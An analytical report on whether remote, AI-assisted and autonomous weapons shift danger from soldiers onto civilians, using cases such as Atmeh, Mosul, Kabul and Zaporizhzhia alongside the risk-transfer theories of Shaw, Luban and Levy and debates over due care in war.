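# When AI lowers risk for its operators, does the risk shift onto outsiders?

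## Operators, outsiders and what autonomy changes

Remote, AI-assisted and autonomous weapons let armed forces attack while their own soldiers stay out of danger. Drones piloted from another country have done this since the early 2000s. More recently, armed forces have added software that proposes targets and drones that select their own. Few people doubt that these weapons make their users safer, but people disagree about whether civilians living where the weapons strike also become safer or take on the danger that the soldiers have escaped.

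### A house with a family in it

In the early hours of 3 February 2022, American special forces raided a house in Atmeh, in north-west Syria. The leader of the Islamic State group (ISIS), Hajji Abdullah, lived on the third floor and a lieutenant on the second. American officials believed that the family on the first floor did not know who was living above them. In *Remarks on the Death of Islamic State of Iraq and Syria*, Biden (2022) said that he had chosen a raid over an air strike to limit civilian casualties, despite the "much greater risk" to American personnel.

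In the White House's *Background Press Call By Senior Administration Officials On U.S. Counterterrorism Operations* (2022), officials described what taking that risk achieved. Engineers had modelled the building beforehand and concluded that it would stay up if Hajji Abdullah blew himself up early on. The soldiers called on the residents to come out, and the first-floor family did. Then an explosion destroyed most of the third floor. The lieutenant and his wife fired on the soldiers from the second floor, and local fighters shot at a helicopter. No American died, and the force brought eight children out. PBS reported that Hajji Abdullah's wife and two children died in the blast and that another child died with the lieutenant and his wife. Democracy Now! put the dead at 13 or more. The officials, who spoke for the side that ran the raid, disputed some of the reported numbers and blamed ISIS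 for every death in the house.

A crewed bomber would have put a few aviators at risk briefly and everyone in the building at much greater risk. Something close to this happened in Mosul on 17 March 2017, when two ISIS snipers in a house were firing on Iraqi soldiers and the local commander asked the American-led coalition for a strike. According to *CJTF-OIR Completes Airstrike Investigation* (2017), a release from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, the coalition dropped one guided bomb on the top floor. Neither the coalition nor the Iraqis knew that civilians were sheltering below. The bomb set off explosives ISIS had stored there, and the house collapsed, killing both snipers, 101 civilians inside and four next door. Another 36 people remained missing. CENTCOM referred only to "Coalition aircraft" without specifying whether they carried a crew, but the civilians were in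 the same danger either way.

A remote pilot runs no physical risk from the strike and can often watch for longer before firing. Watching did not prevent a mistaken strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at the airport killed 13 Americans. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021) reported that a strike cell in Qatar spent eight hours making a series of assumptions that led to the strike. Drone operators then observed a courtyard for four to five minutes while one child parked the car and others stood nearby, according to ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle*. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them under 18 according to a list published by CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in conflict. The Air Force inspector general found confirmation bias, communication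 breakdowns and errors of execution, but no negligence. The commander, General Frank McKenzie, said in remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner that he had believed the strike would protect both American forces and the evacuees at the airport, so the intended beneficiaries included civilians.

The nearest case of a machine selecting the target is a Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station and left it to pick the final target there, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, and that it failed to get round a nearby building. This is one side's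 interpretation of the wreckage, but the physical evidence (a small computer, a camera and no antenna) fits it. Without an antenna, the people who launched the drone could not see who was near the station or call it back.

Four incidents are not enough to rank the four methods. The intelligence differed each time, and the last three drew attention because they went wrong. Being on the spot doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, he authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. But the cases do show that the attackers' danger depends mostly on where they are, while the fate of the people in the building depends more on whether anyone knows they are there, can warn them and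 can still stop the attack.

### Operators, outsiders and expected harm

In this report, *operator* means everyone who uses a system and gains from its safety: crews, soldiers, commanders and the state that deploys it. The Pentagon uses the word more narrowly, for the person who operates a platform, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review of the American directive on autonomous weapons. That would leave out a soldier who no longer has to storm a house because a drone is used instead, even though that soldier may gain more from the drone than its pilot does.

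An *outsider* is someone, usually a civilian in the area, who is exposed to the system's effects but neither runs it nor fights. Enemy fighters are neither operators nor outsiders. The children at Atmeh were outsiders, but the lieutenant's wife was not while she was shooting, if the officials' account is right.

*Risk* means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that people who deploy a weapon they know may behave unpredictably impose a risk on everyone in its area of operation, even when nothing goes wrong. This is a reason to count risk as well as deaths.

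| Way of attacking | Expected operator deaths | Expected deaths in the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raid by 20 soldiers | 20 × 1% = 0.2 | 5 × 4% = 0.2 |
| Bomb from an aircraft with a crew of two | 2 × 0.1% = 0.002 | 5 × 60% = 3 |
| Drone strike at once | 0 | 5 × 60% = 3 |
| Drone strike after hours of watching | 0 | 5 × 10% = 0.5 |

The *safety gain* is the fall in expected harm to operators that a new system brings. If the drone replaces the raid, the gain is 0.2 deaths, and the family's expected deaths rise by 2.8 if the drone strikes at once or by 0.3 if its pilot waits. If the drone replaces the crewed bomber, the gain is tiny. The family is then no worse off with an immediate strike and much better off with a patient one. The same drone can therefore look like a burden on civilians or a benefit to them, depending on what it replaces and how its operators use it. (Expected values also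 flatten some differences that matter. A 1% chance of killing a hundred people comes out the same as the certainty of killing one.)

### Remote control, decision support and autonomy

Under *remote control*, a person steers the weapon and chooses the target from a distance, in real time. Leveringhaus calls this an in-the-loop system. It lowers the operator's exposure in the most direct way, by taking them out of the vehicle. Remote control can include some automation. According to Meduza, the machine vision that Russia and Ukraine had used at scale before the Zaporizhzhia strike locked on to a target only after an operator had chosen it.

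A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to approve. It affects operators' safety indirectly. To strike from a distance, an army needs to know what to hit and where it is, and some of that information has traditionally come from patrols and observers close to the enemy. Software that extracts it from drone video or intercepted calls lets the army strike more targets from a distance and send fewer soldiers to find them.

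AI may also correct mistakes. Ramos thinks that a system that merged sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. He objects to letting the machine make the decision rather than inform it. Whether it only informs the decision depends as much on how people behave as on the design. Human approval becomes a formality if commanders accept a recommendation as binding, and Filler warns in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that they may do so because it is fast and looks authoritative.

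An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), is similar and includes weapons that an operator can override. Leveringhaus distinguishes these on-the-loop systems from out-of-the-loop systems, which run without an operator after launch. American policy permits both in principle. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no rule requires a human in the loop, although officials often cite one.

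The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons by function. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), they are weapons whose sensors trigger a strike when something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. They need not contain AI, so a landmine qualifies. The definition excludes decision-support software and missiles that lock on to a target the operator chose. States have been negotiating their own definition, and in August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged them not to weaken the one in their draft report.

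Autonomy lowers operators' exposure further because no pilot has to stay within radio range and the enemy has no signal to jam or trace. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Outsiders are affected differently because, according to the ICRC, the users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. An out-of-the-loop weapon also removes the human check on the target, which can itself fail, as it did when the Kabul operators looked at the courtyard and misread it.

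So far militaries have mostly contained this problem by limiting how and where they use autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that, mines aside, militaries generally aim these weapons at objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. It also says these limits are eroding as forces widen the range of targets and situations.

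### Three legal duties, and orders on top of them

International humanitarian law governs how parties fight once a war has begun, whatever weapon they use. Three of its duties are directly relevant to the house.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A house is a civilian object, but it can become a military objective while a sniper uses it. If attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires them to treat that person as one.

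*Proportionality* allows for civilian deaths in an attack on a lawful target, but forbids the attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage he expects. The test depends on these expectations, not on the results. In Mosul, the coalition judged a single bomb proportionate without knowing that more than a hundred people were in and beside the house.

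Those who plan or decide on an attack must take *precautions*, meaning feasible steps to spare civilians. They must check the target, choose the less harmful means, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. At Atmeh, calling the residents out and choosing a raid were both precautions. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about how much danger soldiers must accept before a precaution no longer counts as "feasible".

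With autonomous weapons, people must make all three judgements earlier. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can assess anything after that. The commander must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is manageable when the target is a warship, which remains a military objective, but much harder when it is a house whose family may come home after the launch. Filler's view is more permissive, and holds that a commander who authorises certain categories of target within set limits has delegated the execution but kept the responsibility. Under both positions, the duty falls on people and depends on what they could foresee at launch.

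Armies also issue *rules of engagement*, which tell soldiers when and against whom they may use force, and whose approval they need. These rules can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid pilots to bomb any inhabited house without a general's consent. According to the Department of Defense's summary, American policy requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow both the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Because rules of engagement determine how long soldiers must wait before shooting, they also affect how the danger is divided between soldiers and civilians.

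### The question

When a force adopts a system that lowers its own expected losses, does the expected harm to outsiders fall, stay the same or rise, compared with what it would have been without the system?

A comparison between a drone strike and what would have happened without it has to include the possibility of no attack at all. A commander who would never have risked twenty soldiers on a minor target may well send a drone, so the number of attacks matters as much as the harm in each. In the invented figures, a crewed bombing has an expected toll of 3 civilian deaths and a patient drone strike 0.5, so replacing one bombing with seven patient strikes raises the expected toll to 3.5.

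Informed people disagree about whether autonomy will raise or lower the risk to civilians. Leveringhaus reports the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, that they would follow the laws of war more strictly and so reduce casualties. Filler adds that a commander who refuses an AI system that could have spared civilians is also accountable for the result. But the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly warned in August 2026 that the risks had intensified. Al-Monitor (2026), which reported their statement, also quoted the view that use in a broader range of environments is raising the risk to civilians.

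The most serious accusation against these weapons is risk transfer, which means choosing a way of fighting that lowers operators' risk by raising outsiders' risk. A rise in civilian deaths would not be enough to prove it, because the accusation depends on what a force knew and what else it could have done. The people killed in Mosul, for example, may have died because of what the force did not know.

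## Risk transfer: moving danger from soldiers to civilians

The British sociologist Martin Shaw developed the idea of risk transfer to explain wars that Western forces fought mostly with crewed aircraft, cruise missiles and artillery. He set it out in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004) and in a book the following year. He argued that since Vietnam, televised deaths had been the main political risk of going to war, so Western governments had found a way of fighting that kept their own losses very low. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* traces the same aim through decades of American reforms, from the volunteer army of 1973 to networked, precision-guided weapons.

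### Shaw's account

Shaw called this way of fighting risk-transfer militarism and described five elements. Western firepower puts most of the risk of direct killing on enemy fighters. Local allies do as much of the ground fighting as possible. Small massacres of civilians recur, usually killing a handful of people but in many cases 50 to 100, and the worst killed about 400 at the Amiriya shelter in Baghdad in 1991. Governments manage the news so that these deaths do not turn voters against the war. They also tolerate indirect deaths, such as those from wrecked water supplies, more readily than direct ones, because it is harder to prove who caused them.

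The accusation is based on the small massacres. Many anti-aircraft weapons can't reach high altitudes, so a crew that flies above their range is nearly safe. But it is harder to tell a column of army lorries from a column of refugees from that height, or from an artillery position many kilometres away. Each strike therefore has a somewhat higher chance of hitting the wrong people, and over thousands of strikes some errors become practically certain. Planners know this when they choose the height, which is why Shaw called the transfer "deliberate and systematic", although he accepted that nobody intends a particular massacre and that forces try to avoid them.

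He supported the argument with a table of deaths in four wars. He compiled the figures from other people's studies and offered them as orders of magnitude.

| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Enemy fighters killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces | Civilians killed indirectly by Western action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
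| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | few? |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | thousands or tens of thousands? | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 (to January 2002) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 | thousands |

Some of these numbers are very uncertain. The highest estimate of civilians killed directly in Afghanistan is ten times the lowest. The figure for indirect deaths there comes from the analyst Carl Conetta. He started from an estimate of 8,000 to 18,000 deaths from hunger, exposure, illness and injuries suffered while fleeing, and attributed at least 40% of them to the war and the crisis around it. The count of Western soldiers killed is also uncertain. Kaempf gives 139 American deaths in Iraq up to 1 May 2003 and says that only 31 were related to combat, which would make Shaw's 140 much too high.

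Still, the imbalance is so large that better counting would not remove it. By Shaw's figures, Western forces directly killed 14 civilians in the Gulf for each soldier they lost to the enemy, and between 27 and 71 in Iraq. By Conetta's conservative estimate, they killed 1,000 to 1,300 civilians in the first three months in Afghanistan and lost one CIA officer.

Shaw also conceded that Western forces had probably killed more fighters than civilians in all four wars, and that the number of civilians they killed directly was very small compared with Vietnam, Korea or the world wars. He considered "indiscriminate" inappropriate for this bombing, and even described the change as moving risk back from enemy civilians to enemy soldiers. So if the comparison is with the bombing of Vietnam, Western soldiers and foreign civilians both became safer, and no risk was transferred to civilians.

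The remaining charge compares what these forces did with an alternative they mostly did not try, which was to use the same precise weapons but fly lower or send in more troops on foot. Shaw believed that this would have spared more civilians, and that governments reduced the danger to civilians only as far as needed to avoid bad publicity. His table cannot confirm this because it has no figures for the alternative. If soldiers rarely die in a war and civilians often do, the soldiers may have shifted their danger onto civilians. It is also possible that good armour and a weak enemy kept the soldiers safe, and that civilians would have died at the same rate anyway.

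### What altitude did in Kosovo

The most often cited case is NATO's air war of 1999. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo, and it sent in no ground troops until the Serbian government gave way. It generally kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect the pilots. The political scientist Yagil Levy notes in *The Death Hierarchy* (2013) that the American defence secretary, William Cohen, and General Wesley Clark said publicly that avoiding their own casualties had played a major role. According to Amnesty International's *Collateral damage or unlawful killings*, hostile action killed no one on NATO's side.

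The philosopher Jeff McMahan concludes, as many others have, that fewer civilians would have died if NATO had chosen tactics more dangerous for its own side. The best field evidence is less clear. Human Rights Watch visited 42 bomb sites in August 1999 and confirmed 90 incidents in which between 488 and 527 civilians died. The Yugoslav government had put the toll at between 1,200 and 5,000. The deadliest incidents were attacks on convoys and on what pilots took to be military forces in the field, which are the targets pilots most need to see well. Human Rights Watch found insufficient evidence to determine whether altitude had prevented pilots from identifying these targets properly.

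Flying lower would not have prevented many of the other deaths. Cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, killed some 90 to 150 civilians. NATO used only precision-guided weapons on Belgrade, yet the city had as many fatal incidents as any other. Nine incidents followed attacks on targets that Human Rights Watch considered illegitimate, such as the state broadcaster's headquarters. The Pentagon acknowledged 30 incidents. It said that in about a third of them the bomb hit its target but also killed civilians, and it attributed three to a pilot identifying the wrong target. Fourteen remained unexplained.

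Levy cites the American military lawyer Charles Dunlap, who argued that other NATO tactics might have put the local population in more danger. This is plausible for a ground invasion, which would have brought artillery and street fighting into Kosovo's towns. It is less plausible for flying the same aircraft lower to check a convoy. NATO clearly put its crews' safety first, but the number of civilians who died as a result is unknown and may be a fairly small part of the 500.

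One episode supports Shaw's suspicion about publicity. On 7 May, NATO cluster bombs killed civilians in the city of Niš. Within days, after widespread press reports and international criticism, the White House ordered American forces to stop using these weapons, though British aircraft kept dropping them. The order made Serbian civilians safer and, judging by the casualty figures, led to no harm to pilots. At least some of the earlier danger to civilians therefore came from carelessness and had made no one safer.

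### The baseline problem

Even if better records showed that flying lower would have saved a hundred civilians and killed three pilots, people could still disagree about whether NATO had transferred a risk. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, explains why with a scenario in which soldiers enter a city where enemy fighters are scattered among civilians. The soldiers can go from house to house and hold their fire when civilians are present, which he calls Close Engagement. Or they can destroy buildings from a distance with aircraft, artillery or drones, which he calls Distant Engagement. Distant Engagement is safer for the soldiers but worse for the civilians.

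Whether Distant Engagement transfers risk to civilians depends on the *baseline*, the course of action with which we compare the soldiers' choice. If we expect soldiers to take chances for innocent people, those who choose Distant Engagement are offloading their risk onto civilians. If we expect soldiers to protect themselves first, that choice is normal, and those who choose Close Engagement are heroes. The facts are the same in both cases, so a person who calls the choice a "transfer" may already have assumed an answer to the moral question of how much risk soldiers should take for civilians.

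Luban proposes to keep using the word, but without implying blame until the moral argument is complete. He also warns that an army always has more than two choices. It can withdraw, stay where it is, or go around the building.

He proposes a measure, the *risk transfer ratio*, which is the extra risk to civilians from fighting at a distance divided by the risk that soldiers avoid by doing so:

risk transfer ratio = (civilian risk at a distance − civilian risk close up) ÷ (soldiers' risk close up − soldiers' risk at a distance)

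In the invented figures for the family's house, replacing the raid with an immediate drone strike gives a ratio of 2.8 ÷ 0.2, or 14. If the pilot watches for hours first, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5. The ratio is the same whichever tactic one regards as normal, so people who disagree about the baseline can still agree on the size of the trade-off. Luban makes the further claim that a high ratio counts morally against the tactic that is safer for soldiers.

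He doubts that anyone can calculate the ratio in most real cases. An army may know how many soldiers it loses per hundred houses searched, but its estimate of the danger to civilians will often be no better than "pretty risky". The ratio still improves on Shaw's table because it compares two ways of doing the same job, while the table compares two groups of dead in the same war.

A recent dispute about Gaza is largely about how much danger an attacking army should be expected to bear. In *Gaza and the Logic of High-Intensity Urban Warfare*, Orbach, Boxman and colleagues (2026) reject the charge that Israel wrongly transferred risk to Gazan civilians. They say the charge assumes that an attacking army should absorb most of the danger, which armies have rarely done. They cite Aachen and Manila, which American forces devastated in the Second World War partly to limit their own losses. They also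 write that Israeli forces, without local allies to share the danger, "relied more heavily on firepower to reduce their own casualties", which comes close to conceding the risk transfer that Shaw described. But they argue that the alternative, Israeli losses on the scale that the Iraqi army suffered against ISIS, would have been politically and operationally untenable.

They may be right, but that would bear on whether Israel could reasonably have acted otherwise. It would not change the danger to civilians near the target. *Displaced risk* is a term for that danger that doesn't imply a judgment about whether it was justified. It means the extra expected harm to outsiders, compared with a stated baseline, that comes with a measure that makes operators safer. It includes risk transfer, where a force chooses the trade, and also harm that nobody chose.

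### Levy's ratios

Levy accepts Shaw's central idea, but in *Whose Life Is Worth More?* (2019) he argues that Shaw treated the fear of casualties as more or less constant, and so could not explain why the same army transfers more risk in one campaign than in another. He also doubts that wars with such different goals and terrain are comparable. The Gulf War was largely a fight between armies in a desert, and Kosovo was an air campaign against a state.

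Levy describes a *death hierarchy*, a ranking of how much a state values the lives of its soldiers, its own civilians and the enemy's civilians. The ranking shifts with how far the public accepts the deaths of its soldiers and how far people at home and abroad accept the use of force, including its effects on enemy civilians. When tolerance for soldiers' deaths is low but tolerance for force is high, commanders use more firepower and enemy civilians bear the risk. When both are low, the state holds back, and its own civilians may be the ones at risk. For example, Israel agreed to a truce with Hamas in June 2008, despite rocket fire on its border towns, partly because it feared losing soldiers in a ground operation.

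The hierarchy can also change during a war. After 2006, American commanders in Iraq decided that heavy firepower was strengthening the insurgency, and they moved soldiers out of large bases to live among the population. Levy estimated that American forces killed about 2 Iraqi civilians for each soldier they lost in 2004–06 and 1.7 in 2007–09, a smaller drop than the change in doctrine suggests.

He distinguishes two levels of risk transfer. A *strategic* transfer happens when leaders keep ground troops out altogether and rely so heavily on weapons fired from a distance that civilians face more danger. His main example is Kosovo, and he also includes the American drone campaign in Pakistan. A *tactical* transfer happens when leaders do send troops but protect them with artillery, aircraft and drones, as in Fallujah in 2004 and in Gaza. Assessing a strategic transfer means comparing it with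 a ground campaign that never took place, while for a tactical one there may be an earlier battle in the same streets to use as the comparison.

In a 2015 article for The Washington Post, now hosted on the website Good Authority, Levy compared two Israeli operations in Gaza that both included a ground invasion. He used the Israeli military's figures for Gazan deaths, which are much lower than those of the UN inquiries. For Israeli deaths, he counted only soldiers killed directly in the ground fighting.

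| | Cast Lead, 2008–09 | Protective Edge, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israeli soldiers killed | 9 | 44 |
| Gazan civilians killed | 295 | 761 |
| Gazan fighters killed | 709 | 936 |
| Civilians per soldier | 33 | 17 |
| Fighters per soldier | 79 | 21 |
| Civilians per fighter | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Levy concluded that in 2014 Israel accepted more danger for its soldiers than in 2008–09 and still moved more of the remaining danger onto civilians. In 2008–09 the army could stay out of the densest districts, while in 2014 it had orders to destroy tunnels underneath them, and it met Hamas at close quarters. That explains why more soldiers died and why the number of fighters killed per soldier killed fell so steeply. The number of civilians killed per soldier killed fell by about half, which taken alone would suggest that Israel transferred about half as much risk as before, but the number of civilians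 killed per fighter killed doubled. Shaw (2015), in *Israel transfers risk from its soldiers to Gaza civilians*, cited Levy's analysis as a use of his own theory.

The change of mission also weakens Levy's conclusion, because fighting in crowded districts would probably have killed more civilians per fighter even if the army had been as careful as before. So he needs evidence of how the soldiers fought. His method requires him to check three or four ratios against one another and then against that evidence. For 2014 he cites the use of explosives with wide-area effects in dense neighbourhoods, and a soldier's testimony that in areas the army had told civilians to leave, his unit could shoot anyone it saw within about 200 metres. These orders protected soldiers by endangering any civilian who had stayed behind, and they are better evidence of risk transfer than the ratios.

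Levy applied the ratio to the war that began in October 2023 and found that 68 Gazan civilians had been killed for each Israeli soldier killed. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli brigadier general, raised a different objection in *Levy's Anti-IDF Argument Shows a Loss of Moral Direction* (2024). He argued that, by this measure, careless fighting that got many soldiers killed would count as virtue. This is correct as a criticism of that single ratio. Israel had lost about 350 soldiers by then, and losing another 350 in botched assaults would have halved the ratio without making any civilian safer.

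Ortal prefers to count civilians per enemy fighter, and gets about 1.5 for Gaza against between 3 and 10 for the battle of Mosul. That ratio depends on who counts as a fighter. An Israeli army spokesman gave a figure of 2 in December 2023, while +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* implies nearly 5. The ratio also leaves out the risk to soldiers, which a claim about risk transfer has to establish as well as the risk to civilians. Levy's figures have counting problems too. His 2013 paper gave 84 civilians per soldier for Cast Lead, but he later gave 33 for the same operation.

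In *The Israeli army has dropped restraint in Gaza* (2023), Levy compared only periods of bombing without a ground invasion. Civilians made up about 40% of the dead in three earlier campaigns, one third of the dead in May 2023, and at least 61% in the first weeks of the new war, even after he allowed for misfired Palestinian rockets. No Israeli ground offensive was under way in any of these periods, so the need to cover troops already in combat doesn't explain the rise. Levy attributes it mainly to the intensity of the attacks, which came at the expense of precise planning, and to the army becoming less cautious. He adds that the bombing was also meant to reduce the danger to ground troops once they went in. Only this last motive would make the rise a case of risk transfer, and how much of the rise it explains cannot be determined from the figures.

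### Danger that goes to allies, or comes from the enemy

Shaw's theory also covers shifts of danger, such as those onto local allies, that are better kept separate from risk transfer to civilians. Kaempf notes that the United States had only 214 CIA operatives and special forces soldiers on the ground when the Taliban regime collapsed in November 2001, because Afghan militias did most of the fighting. Orbach and colleagues add that the Afghan army and police suffered an estimated 69,000 to 92,000 casualties in the long war that followed, compared with 3,621 coalition deaths. They also report that Iraqi forces lost more than 1,200 dead in the battle of Mosul, far more than the Americans.

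This may be unfair to the allies, but they are fighters and so not outsiders. It can make civilians safer or put them in more danger. Local troops may know a neighbourhood well enough to tell who lives in a house, but they may also ask for a bomb when they come under fire, as the Iraqi commander did in Mosul in March 2017. The two snipers posed little danger to the coalition's aircrew. The bomb was meant to protect Iraqi soldiers, so a count of coalition casualties alone would not show who benefited from the strike.

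Risk also shifts when soldiers are so well protected that some of their enemies attack civilians instead. Renic and Kaempf (2023) call this *casualty displacement* in *Violence re-directed*. For example, an insurgent group that cannot reach a drone's pilot on another continent might bomb a market. Renic and Kaempf place the primary blame on those who attack civilians, whatever their motives. But they hold that an army that can foresee this reaction shares some responsibility and must do what it feasibly can to prevent it, even if that means protecting its own troops less. This extends Michael Walzer's principle of due care, which requires soldiers to reduce the danger that their own actions impose on civilians.

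More accurate weapons do not prevent casualty displacement, in which insurgents who can no longer attack soldiers attack civilians instead. A force could strike only enemy fighters and still leave civilians in greater danger than before. Displacement is also much harder to establish than risk transfer. Insurgents attack civilians for many reasons, including sectarian hatred and the wish to punish collaborators, so a rise in such attacks after soldiers withdraw behind armour or screens is not enough to prove it. That would take signs that the group had preferred to attack soldiers and changed its targets when it no longer could. Where that link holds, the extra harm is displaced risk rather than risk transfer in the narrow sense, because the force did not make itself safer by killing those civilians itself.

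### Three cases

A choice counts as risk transfer only if the operators' gain comes from the outsiders' loss. The invented figures for the house show what this definition includes and leaves out.

| Change of method | Expected deaths among operators | Expected deaths in the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient drone strike replaces crewed bomber | falls by 0.002 | falls by 2.5 |
| Immediate drone strike replaces crewed bomber | falls by 0.002 | unchanged |
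| Immediate drone strike replaces raid | falls by 0.2 | rises by 2.8 |

When a patient drone strike replaces the bomber, both groups become safer, so no risk moves from one to the other. The family may still be in considerable danger, with an expected toll of half a death. Someone may object to the strike for that reason, but the objection would have applied more strongly to the bomber.

When a drone replaces the bomber and its pilot fires at once, the aircrew are safer and the family's risk is unchanged. Hours of watching would have prevented 2.5 expected deaths at no risk to anyone on the force's side, so a critic could make the serious objection that the force kept the whole benefit of the drone for itself. But the force neglected a precaution rather than transferring risk, because skipping the watching made it no safer. The American use of cluster bombs over Serbia before the order of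 May 1999 seems to be a case of the same kind.

When an army strikes a house with a drone at once instead of sending soldiers to raid it, the soldiers are safer but a family inside is in more danger, in both cases because nobody comes to the door. If the commander knew that a family lived there, could have sent soldiers, and chose the drone to protect them from the risk of a raid, this is risk transfer in the full sense. If he had checked properly and had no way of knowing about the family, the risk to them is just as great, but it is displaced risk, because he did not choose to endanger them to protect his soldiers. The distinction matters for blame and for what an army should change, since better intelligence would fix the second problem but might do nothing about the first.

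The definition does not cover one comparison, in which the alternative to the drone was no attack at all. The soldiers would have been safe either way, so no risk has moved from them to the family. Yet the family's expected toll has risen from zero to 3, the largest increase of any comparison.

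## How much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians

Whether a commander wrongs civilians by sending a drone instead of soldiers depends on how much danger the soldiers should have accepted to spare them. Philosophers, lawyers and officers argued about this long before drones existed, and nearly all assumed that soldiers can make civilians safer only by taking more risk themselves.

### Frank Richards and the cellars

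The argument usually starts from the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. It allows an attacker to do something he knows will kill civilians, provided the target is legitimate, he does not intend their deaths, and the deaths are not out of proportion to the target's value. The doctrine is the conventional moral justification for the legal rule of proportionality, although Trumbull challenges it in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (2023).

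The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that the doctrine is too lenient on soldiers. Luban explains that an officer who knows a bomb will hit both a gun and a family could satisfy the doctrine by concentrating on the gun and dropping the bomb anyway. Walzer therefore proposed a principle of due care, under which soldiers must also intend not to harm the civilians and must show this by taking precautions, including some that put the soldiers themselves in danger.

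Walzer's best-known example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to clear cellars in a French village. The safest method was to throw in a grenade and look afterwards. Richards knew some cellars held civilians, so he shouted first, even though any Germans inside might have come out firing. At one cellar he and another man had shouted twice without an answer and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to reply. Walzer thought Richards was fighting well, as we expect soldiers to, rather than being a hero.

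Luban tests that judgment with invented odds. In his example, shouting a warning gives Richards a 50% chance of death or injury if there are Germans in the cellar, while throwing the grenade without a warning is safe for him but certain to harm any civilians inside. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, shouting exposes him to a 5% risk (0.5 × 0.1). Luban puts the risk transfer ratio at 100% to 5%, or 20. (This treats the civilians as certainly present. If they are in only nine of every ten occupied cellars, the ratio is 18 for a single civilian and 90 for a family of five.) If the risk to Richards were 50%, Luban thinks shouting would be heroic and nobody could demand it, so the size of the soldier's own risk matters as well as the ratio.

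Walzer never specified exactly how much risk soldiers must accept. He and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit later wrote that soldiers need not take suicidal risks, or risks that make the mission "impossibly difficult". One of Walzer's historical cases suggests roughly where he sets the limit. During the Second World War, British and Norwegian officials sent commandos instead of bombers against a heavy-water plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, because a raid was less likely to hurt civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died. The second destroyed the plant without losses. After the Germans restarted production and tightened security, American aircraft bombed the plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer considered that attack justified.

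### Citizens in uniform

The most direct challenge to due care came in 2005, when Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. It gives first priority to protecting the state's own civilians and those in territory under its "effective control", such as land it occupies. The state's soldiers come next, followed by foreign civilians anywhere else. The army should still try to spare this last group, but not by putting soldiers in extra danger.

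Kasher and Yadlin base the ranking on two premises. The first is that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", in Israel often a conscript, whose life is as precious as anyone else's, so the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. The second is that a state has stronger duties to people under its control than to people outside it. They argue that if militants mix with civilians in a place the state does not control, the state is not responsible for the mixing and has no reason to endanger its soldiers because of it.

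McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, rejects both arguments. Nobody in the debate had claimed that a soldier's life was worth less than a civilian's, and if the two are worth the same, it does not follow that the soldier's comes first. To answer the argument from the state's duty to its own people, he imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. She may well have a duty to keep him safe, but her instruction cannot make it permissible for him to hurt bystanders if it otherwise would not be. He adds that a sacrifice too great for a state to demand of its own citizens is certainly too great to impose on other people. This is hard to answer, since civilians abroad have even less reason than the soldiers to suffer for that state's defence.

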